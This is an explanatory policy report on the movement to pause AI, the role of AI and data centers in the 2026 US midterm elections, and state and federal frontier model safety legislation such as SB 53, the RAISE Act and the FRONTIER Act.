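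California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Private plaintiffs can ask for an order to stop a practice, but not for damages, and they must first show that they lost money or property because of it. California's highest court ruled in 2023 that the staff time and money an advocacy group spends responding to a practice can sometimes count as such a loss, so the nonprofits could plausibly sue.

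Their harder problem is the lack of a specific safety standard. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant could rely on a federal environmental law, and West German judges could apply a strict licensing standard. A California judge would have to use a general business law to decide how dangerous an AI model is allowed to be, and might well leave that decision to the legislature.

The suit could have some effect even if the plaintiffs do not win. If the judge lets it proceed, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question executives under oath, and what they learn might help legislators write a safety law. If they win completely, an order against five companies would weaken the position of the largest American developers but might not make AI much safer, because competitors, including those in China, could continue.

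### Whether warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms

Some critics of the pause movement argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and false information. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

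The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

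People who read about existential risks rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not become less worried about immediate harms overall, and in the first experiment they rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing such harms. Every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

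In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found no such decrease.

These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget other problems. They are much weaker evidence about legislatures, because limited hearing time can force a committee to choose between problems that a person can worry about at the same time. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the result does not settle whether such warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

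Another version of the criticism is that warnings of extinction attract investment in AI, which then distracts from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the warnings. It accepts that executives can distract from present harms when they resist regulation and promise to regulate themselves.

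Later experiments have tested which warnings move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tried messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers, who work in campaigning and policy, suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate an unprecedented disaster to their own lives.

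In March 2026, Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, published a larger trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers used an index with a maximum of 100 to measure their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58 and extinction 14. Anger predicted action, while anxiety did not. Reading about AI in warfare made people more concerned about extinction than reading about extinction itself did, perhaps because it showed them concretely how a catastrophe could happen.

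If these results are right, displacement threatens safety oversight more than it threatens rules on present harms. Campaigners who need supporters have a reason to talk about electricity, jobs and children, and legislators may then write rules on those subjects. Trippenbach and colleagues expect such campaigns to create demand for broader measures too, but they tested messages and did not follow any campaign to a law. Their evidence also predates Coxon's resignation, which suggests that a warning of extinction can attract wide attention when the person giving it has made a personal sacrifice.

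### Joining the wider backlash

Pause campaigners disagree about whether to ally with people who oppose AI for other reasons. In *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, Hauser (2026) argues that campaigners who really believe humanity is in danger should accept imprecise measures, including limits on data centers. Hauser, who leads the Revolving Door Project, which investigates corporate influence on government, argues that people in a crisis should want a remedy for the main problem almost regardless of its side effects. He compares such measures to chemotherapy, which harms healthy cells, and to knocking down part of a building to contain a fire.

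Hauser's argument works only if the measure helps with the main problem, as chemotherapy does by killing cancer cells. But local limits on data centers would probably delay frontier developers by a few months at most. The argument is stronger for larger limits, even if their supporters care mostly about electricity bills.

Opponents of an alliance worry that a government trying to satisfy public anger will restrict the wrong things. One critic of AI protests wants to ban only systems that could kill large numbers of people and keep narrow AI tools legal, but fears that politicians will instead hear a demand to restrict a beneficial technology. GM crop regulation supports this concern, since EU law for years treated gene-edited plants more strictly than conventional plants with the same changes.

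Supporters of an alliance reply that the public can force politicians to act while experts write the rules. They often cite Britain's Online Safety Act. After 14-year-old Molly Russell died in 2017, her father campaigned against the harmful material that social media had shown her. The resulting law covered far more than that material, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. Public anger about one harm helped create a regulator with growing powers, but that regulator mainly polices content and the design of online services. The case does not show that similar anger would produce tests for dangerous abilities in frontier models.

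An alliance could also make AI safety a partisan cause. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing factions rather than two sides, and the 2025 statement drew signatures from both left and right. A coalition built around one party's demands could lose the support of the other party's legislators. But opposition to data centers crosses party lines, so this risk counts more against some allies than others.

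*US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a separate disagreement between safety advocates who want to persuade developers to stop advancing AI and those who want the most responsible developers to stay ahead. The newsletter is published by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs. Advocates who favor one company have less reason to join a backlash against the whole industry, since a data center ban would slow that company too. Their approach is also more likely to entrench the company they favor, because rules that keep it ahead could protect it from competition even if its safety record got worse.

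### Militant tactics

Most pause groups reject violence, but some individuals on the edges of the movement have not. In November 2025 StopAI said it had cut ties with a cofounder who had abandoned nonviolence, and OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside because of a threat. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man accused of throwing a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then threatening the company's headquarters. The suspect had posted in PauseAI's online chat group, and PauseAI condemned the attack. The shooting at an Indianapolis council member's home over a data center happened the same month.

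Researchers call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. In experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson and colleagues found that radical tactics in the animal rights and climate movements increased support for moderate groups, which seemed less extreme by comparison. Polling by Social Change Lab found a similar pattern after British climate protesters blocked roads.

The effects on a movement's cause are more mixed. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports a randomized trial in which some British participants read an article about disruptive protests. They became more likely to name the environment among the country's main problems and slightly more likely to support climate policies. But fewer of them described themselves as environmentalists, and their concern about climate change and intentions to act did not measurably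 change.

These studies concern disruption such as blocked roads, so they are not evidence that attacks on people would help. Studies of violence mostly find that it harms a movement. Omar Wasow found that violent protests in the 1960s moved nearby white voters toward the Republicans, while nonviolent ones helped the Democrats. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth argues that movements generally have to choose between fringe violence and diverse participation. The pause movement has more to lose from violence than most movements, because some of its most credible supporters work at the companies it opposes and could become targets.

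### Harrison's estimates from history

Charlie Harrison, who had taken part in AI protests, published two studies in 2023 on what the pause movement could learn from earlier ones. In the first, he looked for technologies that had strong commercial or geopolitical support but that people opposed because of large risks. He spent only a few hours on each case, then estimated how many percentage points protest had added to the probability of the outcome.

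| Outcome | Harrison's estimate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Harvard cancels a test flight for research on dimming sunlight | 30 to 60 |
| British researchers cancel a similar experiment | 10 to 30 |
| Kazakhstan gives up its nuclear weapons | 5 to 15 |
| Sweden ends its nuclear weapons program | 1 to 15 |
| President Reagan becomes more open to arms control | 20 to 40 |
| Later treaties limit nuclear weapons | 5 to 15 |
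| Britain adopts stricter climate targets in 2019 | 40 to 70 |
| Germany closes its nuclear reactors | 10 to 30 |
| Countries ban ozone-destroying chemicals in the 1970s | 5 to 25 |
| International rules on those chemicals become stricter from 1990 | 1 to 10 |
| The EU stops approving GM crops | 30 to 50 |

The ranges are one person's judgments, and Harrison warned that he might have missed important facts. He originally measured the effect of protest as 100% minus the probability of the outcome without protest, which assumes that protest made the outcome certain. After a reader found this mistake, he changed the definition to compare the probabilities with and without protest.

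The estimate also depends on what counts as protest. For Germany, 10 to 30 points is plausible if protest means the marches after the Fukushima accident, but it seems low if protest includes the four decades of organizing that created an antinuclear party and brought it into government. Harrison also mostly chose cases in which somebody restrained the technology, so his list can't show how often protest fails.

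For the second, more thorough study, Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of GM crops in Europe and surveyed six historians. He concluded that small protests can influence policy and that a trigger event need not be a disaster. But he thought a pause on AI was unlikely soon because the movement had no allies in power. He recommended that campaigners ally with artists and blame particular companies for an injustice instead of quoting probabilities of extinction.

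Some of the conditions Harrison described have changed. The movement now has more political allies, including the sponsors of the national data center moratorium bill in Congress. Harrison also thought that biotechnology companies had lobbied harder than AI companies were in 2023, and estimated that they spent more than $140 million on US lobbying between 1998 and 2003. But by 2026, a single election committee backed by AI investors and executives had $125 million.

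### Limits of the historical comparisons

One reader objected that AI resembles railroads more than any technology on Harrison's list, because governments consider it essential to national competition and companies could spend tens of billions of dollars defending it. Harrison replied that other industries also had much at stake. Germany's 2010 decision to keep its reactors running longer was worth about €73 billion in extra profits to energy companies, and the government reversed it the next year. He agreed that AI is more strategically important than the technologies he studied.

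Comparisons with nuclear technology have attracted similar criticism. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect and is developing quickly in an uncertain direction. Private organizations also do much of the research, and experts disagree about the risks.

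Hatz replies that comparing two technologies can be useful because they differ. For example, in 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Campaigners for an AI treaty can learn from that failure without assuming that AI works like a nuclear weapon. But most of the works Hatz reviewed concern governments, so they offer little guidance on what a protest movement can achieve.

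Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, likewise uses historical analogies only to suggest patterns that might recur. He criticizes forecasts of gradual AI catastrophe for assuming that people will hardly resist. He expects some people to mobilize against AI and others to mobilize in response to defend it. The history of other technologies is better evidence that both sides would mobilize than it is for any estimate of which would win.

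Campaigns to pause AI have less time to act than opponents of nuclear power had, which is one reason for caution in comparing the two. American regulators took years to review a reactor's license application, and opponents could use that time to organize. AI companies can train and release several models before a single lawsuit reaches trial. A pause campaign therefore needs a law that already applies when a new model is ready, or a court order early in the case.

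AI development is also difficult to monitor. Opponents of a reactor knew where it would be years before it opened, and French activists could find crop trials from a government list. Data centers are visible too, but outsiders cannot tell whether the computers inside are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Campaigners depend on company disclosures and employees for that information, so rules on reporting and whistleblowers would help them even without a pause.

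Private funding also gives campaigners less leverage over AI developers. Congress ended the main American breeder reactor project by refusing to fund it, and Harvard's advisers could halt an experiment on dimming sunlight. Frontier AI developers raise most of their money from investors and customers, so there is no comparable public budget to cut.

Investors also expect large profits from AI, and this may be the most important difference. American utilities lost interest in reactors when electricity demand slowed, and European supermarkets gave up almost nothing when they dropped GM ingredients, so opponents in both cases were pushing companies that had other reasons to retreat. AI companies would give up far more by agreeing to a pause. Harrison notes that they have no obvious substitute to sell, unlike the chemical companies that could replace the products destroying the ozone layer.

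The railroad comparison is less discouraging for safety oversight than for a pause. Nobody stopped American railroads from expanding, but farmers' campaigns against unfair rates helped lead Congress to create a federal regulator in 1887. Railroad workers and reformers then campaigned against the manual couplings that crushed brakemen between cars, and in 1893 Congress required automatic couplers and better brakes. Those campaigners could point to thousands of deaths and injuries every year and to equipment that already worked, while pause campaigners are asking for protection from a disaster that hasn't happened and that researchers can't yet reliably prevent.

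## AI in the 2026 United States midterm elections

AI was a major campaign issue for the first time in the congressional elections of November 3, 2026. Democrats won both chambers, many of them after promising to restrict data centers or stand up to technology companies, and the AI industry's main election network lost three of its most competitive races. Some Democrats and campaigners called this a mandate to regulate AI. There is good evidence that voters wanted action on data centers, but much less that they wanted safety oversight. Most of the losing candidates backed by the industry were also Republicans, in a very bad year for their party.

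### The committees and their donors

Most of the AI money went through super PACs. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it does not give money to candidates or plan its advertising with them. It must disclose its donors, but a donor can be a nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret.

In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) sorts the AI committees into three blocs. The first is Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. The network wants light regulation and a single federal law that preempts state AI laws. It argues that regulation entrenches established companies, though OpenAI, which Greg Brockman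 helps run, is itself an established company.

Public First wants binding rules for frontier developers and tries to win support for them in both parties. Like Leading the Future, it runs one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, but *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not allow the nonprofit to spend the company's donations on elections. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the Public First network $1 million, and some of the company's researchers also donated to the network's super PACs.

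The third bloc is two populist committees that mainly object to who controls AI. Guardrails Alliance gets its money from AI industry employees and two unions of teachers and professors. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. Both committees try to make the industry's support a liability for candidates who receive it.

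Supporters of regulation outspent the industry. Federal records as of November 6 showed that Leading the Future and its allies had spent $27.9 million, and the other two blocs $44.4 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a higher total of $79 million across 68 seats, from a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

Leading the Future had much more money than these records show it spending. It had raised over $140 million by October (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*) and finished with just over $20 million. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation. The rest probably went to things the federal totals leave out, such as staff, state elections and general advertising about AI.

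### Winners and losers

The two large networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. According to Sledge, $21.3 million of this went to a single contest, the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's frontier model safety law. Public First supported him and spent almost twice as much. Bores lost, so Leading the Future could claim to have punished a legislator for regulating AI, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

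The networks became more cautious after that. In late October, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

| Network or committee | Its position | Candidates who won | Candidates who lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Supported | Jared Moskowitz (D, Florida) and candidates in safe seats | Darline Graham (R, South Carolina Senate), Aaron Flint (R, Montana), Laurie Buckhout (R, North Carolina) |
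| Public First | Supported | Manny Rutinel (D, Colorado), Brian Poindexter (D, Ohio), Bob Brooks (D, Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (D, California), Pete Ricketts (R, Nebraska Senate) | Carlos De La Cruz (R, Texas), Alex Mealer (R, Texas), Rhett Marques (R, Alabama), Scott Singer (R, Florida) |
| Tomorrow Together | Opposed | None | Jon Husted (R, Ohio Senate), Roger Marshall (R, Kansas Senate), Juan Ciscomani (R, Arizona), Tom Barrett (R, Michigan), Derrick Van Orden (R, Wisconsin), Rob Bresnahan (R, Pennsylvania) |
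| Guardrails Alliance | Opposed | None | Jon Husted, Aaron Flint, Laurie Buckhout, Jay Feely (R, Arizona), Jimmy Gomez (D, California) |

The table uses the general election results that Gage lists. Graham was the industry's most expensive loss in a close race. Press reports put Leading the Future's spending on her at $4.8 million, but the federal records Gage used show $3.2 million. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline".

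A committee's win rate is a poor measure of its influence if it mostly supports candidates who were going to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say*, reports that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's largest super PAC, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Leading the Future's victories in safe seats are likewise weak evidence of its influence.

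Crypto and AI committees backed the losing side in nine of the first 12 competitive races with a result, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). The committees had spent $74.7 million on losing campaigns in those races and $28.3 million on winning ones. But most of that money came from the crypto industry, including the $64 million it spent trying to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate.

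### What the advertisements talked about

Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) reports that Democrats ran about $60 million of advertisements about AI or the power of technology companies in 136 races for Congress or governor. It says Democrats and their allies ran only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies, and its count includes advertisements that had little to do with AI.

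The most common messages linked technology companies and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. In North Carolina, for example, an advertisement attacked Buckhout for accepting support from an AI super PAC. Candidates also promised to protect children, blamed AI for denials of health coverage, and called for pauses on data centers. Some warned about AI's dangers, but Tech Oversight presents this as one of several newer messages rather than a main theme.

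Its overview does not list job losses, which is surprising because most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, heard young union members worry about their careers (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). He said policymakers did not yet have strong answers. That may be why candidates preferred to campaign on data centers, where they could promise something simple.

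The best-known campaigns focused on data centers. Brown's advertisements called his opponent, Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio", and Gina Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centers. In their victory speeches, Brown told supporters that he did not work for data centers, and Andrews said that communities should make their own decisions rather than have billionaires and data center companies make them. These remarks were about who holds power, not the safety of AI models. *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) collects both speeches.

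Tech Oversight argues that the number of advertisements is evidence, because campaigns test a message before spending heavily on it. This reasonably suggests that the message was popular with the voters campaigns wanted to reach, but it doesn't show that the message decided many races. For example, the group cites a Nebraska advertisement that attacked Ricketts over tax breaks for Meta, but he won.

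### The exit poll

NBC News asked voters how much various issues had mattered in their vote for Congress. For "AI and data centers", 23% chose "crucial" and 33% chose "major", adding up to the 56% that supporters of regulation often quote. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) shows that four other issues ranked higher.

| Issue in the NBC exit poll | Crucial or major factor |
|---|---|
| Government corruption | 90% |
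| Cost of living | 89% |
| The war in Iran | 74% |
| Immigration enforcement | 73% |
| AI and data centers | 56% |

The poll combined AI and data centers in one item, so a person worried about electricity bills and a person worried about human extinction would have given the same answer. It also let voters call any number of issues important. Few voters picked AI or data centers when pollsters made them choose one issue. In a survey by TrueDot.ai just before the election, 3% named data centers as the most important issue in their vote, which ranked 14th of 15 issues. The Republican polling firm Cygnal found that 1% named AI as the issue that drove their vote, the lowest share for any issue.

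TrueDot also tested how much the wording matters. It asked half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half first whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, then asked only those who said yes how much. 33% of this half said data centers had influenced their vote. If NBC's figure were inflated in the same proportion, the true share would be about 32%. This estimate is rough because the questions differed and OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey. But TrueDot assigned people to the two versions at random, so the gap is good evidence that a direct question exaggerates an issue's influence.

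The AP Voter Poll found that about one in four voters called AI data centers "crucial", close to NBC's 23%. The share of Americans who named AI as a policy priority more than doubled between December 2025 and September 2026, to 16%, though it was still far below the share who named the cost of living, according to *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026).

### AI and the Democratic wave

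Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and at least seven Senate seats, including one in Kansas, where they had last won a Senate race in 1932. A committee that mostly opposed Republicans would have had a good record that year whatever its advertisements said. All 11 of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together's general election targets lost. Both committees opposed Husted, so this counts 10 candidates, nine of them Republicans. Gage also warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the committees' money from that of the Democratic wave.

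Gomez was the only Democrat among the 10, so a swing from Republicans to Democrats cannot explain his loss to Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist. His defeat could reflect anger at AI money, but Gonzales-Torres was also further to the left, so this one race is weak evidence of such anger.

Comparing candidates within each party is a better test of whether support for AI regulation helped them win. If it had, Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's, but most of Public First's Republicans lost. Of the candidates in the table whom either network supported, all five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost. In Florida, Leading the Future's Democrat, Moskowitz, defeated Public First's Republican, Singer. Party predicted the results much better than a candidate's side in the AI dispute. The numbers are small, and the networks chose their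 candidates for their own reasons, so AI may still have changed some margins.

Wealthy donors and candidates also lost races that had little to do with AI. *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’* (Gioino, 2026) lists defeats for Elon Musk's preferred candidate in Texas and for two billionaire candidates, Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson. Voters may have been rejecting rich donors in general.

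In exit polls by CBS News, 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community, including 62% of Republicans. But Republicans who opposed one still voted mostly for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

The advocacy group Climate Power commissioned a different exit poll, which gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). That does not show that data centers won votes for Democrats either. NBC's poll had Democrats ahead on every issue except immigration (Knox, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, 2026), so people who had already decided to vote Democratic may have preferred the party on data centers too.

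AI is most likely to have mattered in close contests. Brown beat Husted by about five points after making data centers central to his campaign. If the issue moved 3% of the electorate from Husted to Brown, it changed the margin by six points, which was enough to decide the race, but nobody has shown that it moved that many voters. Brown was also a former senator with a large following, and Democrats won the Ohio governorship on the same day.

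### The dispute over a mandate

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, described them as an early tremor before a much larger earthquake. The journalist Casey Newton wrote that Democrats had won a mandate to control frontier developers and data centers, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). Merchant (2026) wrote in *A generative election* that data centers were perhaps the only thing that did worse than Republicans.

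The local ballot measures are the strongest support for these claims because voters decided directly on data centers, and nearly all the measures went against them. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) relies instead on the exit poll and calls data centers a top issue. This overstates their importance, since they ranked below corruption, living costs, a war and immigration.

Lundry thinks the election was about affordability, and that people who had no way to vote against grocery prices could vote against a data center they expected to raise their power bills. TrueDot's results support this reading. When asked what worried them about data centers, 23% of respondents chose electricity bills and 15% chose harms from AI. Feeling ignored also mattered, since 28% said that politicians who weren't listening had affected their vote.

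Other skeptics doubt that Democrats agree on what to do. In *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, Franzen (2026) sees no single Democratic mandate on AI, because the party's new senators come from very different states. In *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*, Edwards-Levy (2026) describes a coalition united against President Trump but divided over which issues mattered most. Mamo warned against treating local opposition as a national demand, since some places want the investment.

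*Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Gardner, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, distinguishes AI's role in the campaign, its role in voters' decisions and the election's consequences for policy. The distinction is useful here because the evidence is uneven. AI was clearly prominent in the campaign, but it probably changed fewer votes than the advertising suggests. The consequences for policy could still be large, because politicians respond to what they think made their colleagues lose.

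Voters wanted the new Congress to act. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. But a crackdown could as easily mean higher taxes, electricity rules or limits on political donations as compulsory testing. The calls for safety oversight came from other speakers at the event where Cygnal's founder presented these results. Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, wanted a federal agency that could evaluate AI systems before release, and the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily suggested testing and incident reports.

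### How candidates and companies reacted

Politicians began changing their positions before the election. A Heatmap poll in September 2025 found the public evenly divided on data centers, with 44% in favor, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). By August 2026, candidates in both parties were hurrying to distance themselves from projects their leaders had encouraged, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). That month, the committee that runs Republican Senate campaigns reportedly called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck".

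Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, so the shift did not guarantee reelection. On November 11, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri became the highest-ranking Republican to support a nationwide moratorium on data centers, according to Mathis's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026). Democrats who firmly oppose data centers will govern Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where developers have been building many of them, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

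The industry's donors also have reason to reconsider. Brockman withdrew the $25 million after pressure from technology workers, according to Curi, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The withdrawal is better evidence of the opposition's influence than the election results, because it happened before the vote and followed a specific demand. Leading the Future says it will continue through 2028. Its money could still matter in primaries, where fewer people vote and party loyalty does not decide the result.

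Support for limits on AI crosses party lines most clearly on local data centers. Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in local votes on them. Among party leaders, however, Republicans emphasize competition with China, while Democrats are more critical of AI and have led efforts to restrict data centers, according to PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*.

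Republican voters are less willing to stop AI development than to oppose local data centers. In a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), about 55% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27% preferred a pause. Only 29% would support a data center within ten miles of their home. A Republican legislator therefore has more to gain from opposing a local project than from supporting a pause, though the poll suggests these voters could accept safety rules that let development continue.

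Control of Congress gives Democrats the power to question executives and demand documents without the president's agreement, but passing a law is harder. Newton recalled that Congress spent years criticizing social media companies after the 2016 election and never passed meaningful regulation, leaving the task mostly to judges and juries.

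## Frontier safety bills in Congress and the states

Three states have enacted laws on frontier model safety, while Congress has debated several bills and passed none. Expert advocates and AI companies did most of the bargaining over the state laws, before the mass opposition of 2026 formed. Organized groups have had a clearer effect on the federal bills, mainly by resisting attempts to override state law.

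### The state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts most of its duties on those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

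SB 53 requires every covered developer to publish a report when it releases a new model. The developer must also tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows SB 53 closely. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Illinois has since enacted its own law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident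 reporting.

Both earlier laws began as stricter bills. In 2024 state senator Scott Wiener got a bill through California's legislature that would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener based much of SB 53 on their recommendations. Advocacy groups such as Encode AI sponsored the new bill, and Anthropic endorsed it.

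New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to replace most of the text with provisions like California's.

Mass opposition therefore had little to do with either law. Favorable polls may have reassured legislators, but experts largely chose the approach, and companies got the strongest provisions removed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, so the states adopted weaker rules than a leading developer had once proposed.

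The American Enterprise Institute report defends California's SB 53, arguing that requiring transparency is the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But a developer can comply with the law by publishing a weak safety framework and following it, and the law gives the state no power to stop the release of a dangerous model.

### The fight over preemption

The federal government tried to stop state frontier safety laws before most of them existed. A proposed ten-year suspension of state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them.

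A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the administration still needed judges or Congress to override one. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* lists a commentary predicting that the order would fail in court. The order did not deter New York, where Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week later, or Illinois, whose legislature passed its bill the following spring.

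On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but still allowed them to regulate how people use the models.

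Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general would have helped enforce the federal version. The bill would also have overridden a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data.

Many AI companies and the Trump administration wanted one federal rule to preempt state laws, and they had a reasonable argument. A company that has to satisfy many different state rules spends money on lawyers that it could spend on testing, and these costs hurt small companies most. The argument is weaker for the state frontier laws, because they were nearly identical and already exempted small developers from their main duties.

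The draft drew opposition from several groups. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. ARI's president, Brad Carson, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake". The Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed the freeze. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed the draft, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours, although three Democrats had helped release it.

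Some conservatives also objected to preemption, including Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, who called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The article also describes activists on the left and right who wanted far-reaching state rules. Most of these opponents were defending laws on children, consumers or workers. Together with the safety groups, they formed a much larger coalition than safety advocates could have assembled alone.

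### The FRONTIER Act in July

Obernolte and Trahan took the safety provisions out of the June draft and introduced them as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a system that goes well beyond the state laws.

A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. Large developers would hire auditors each year to check that they had followed their frameworks. The very largest would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the government, to judge whether the frameworks were good enough. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary.

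The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. Breaking an order could cost the developer $10 million a day.

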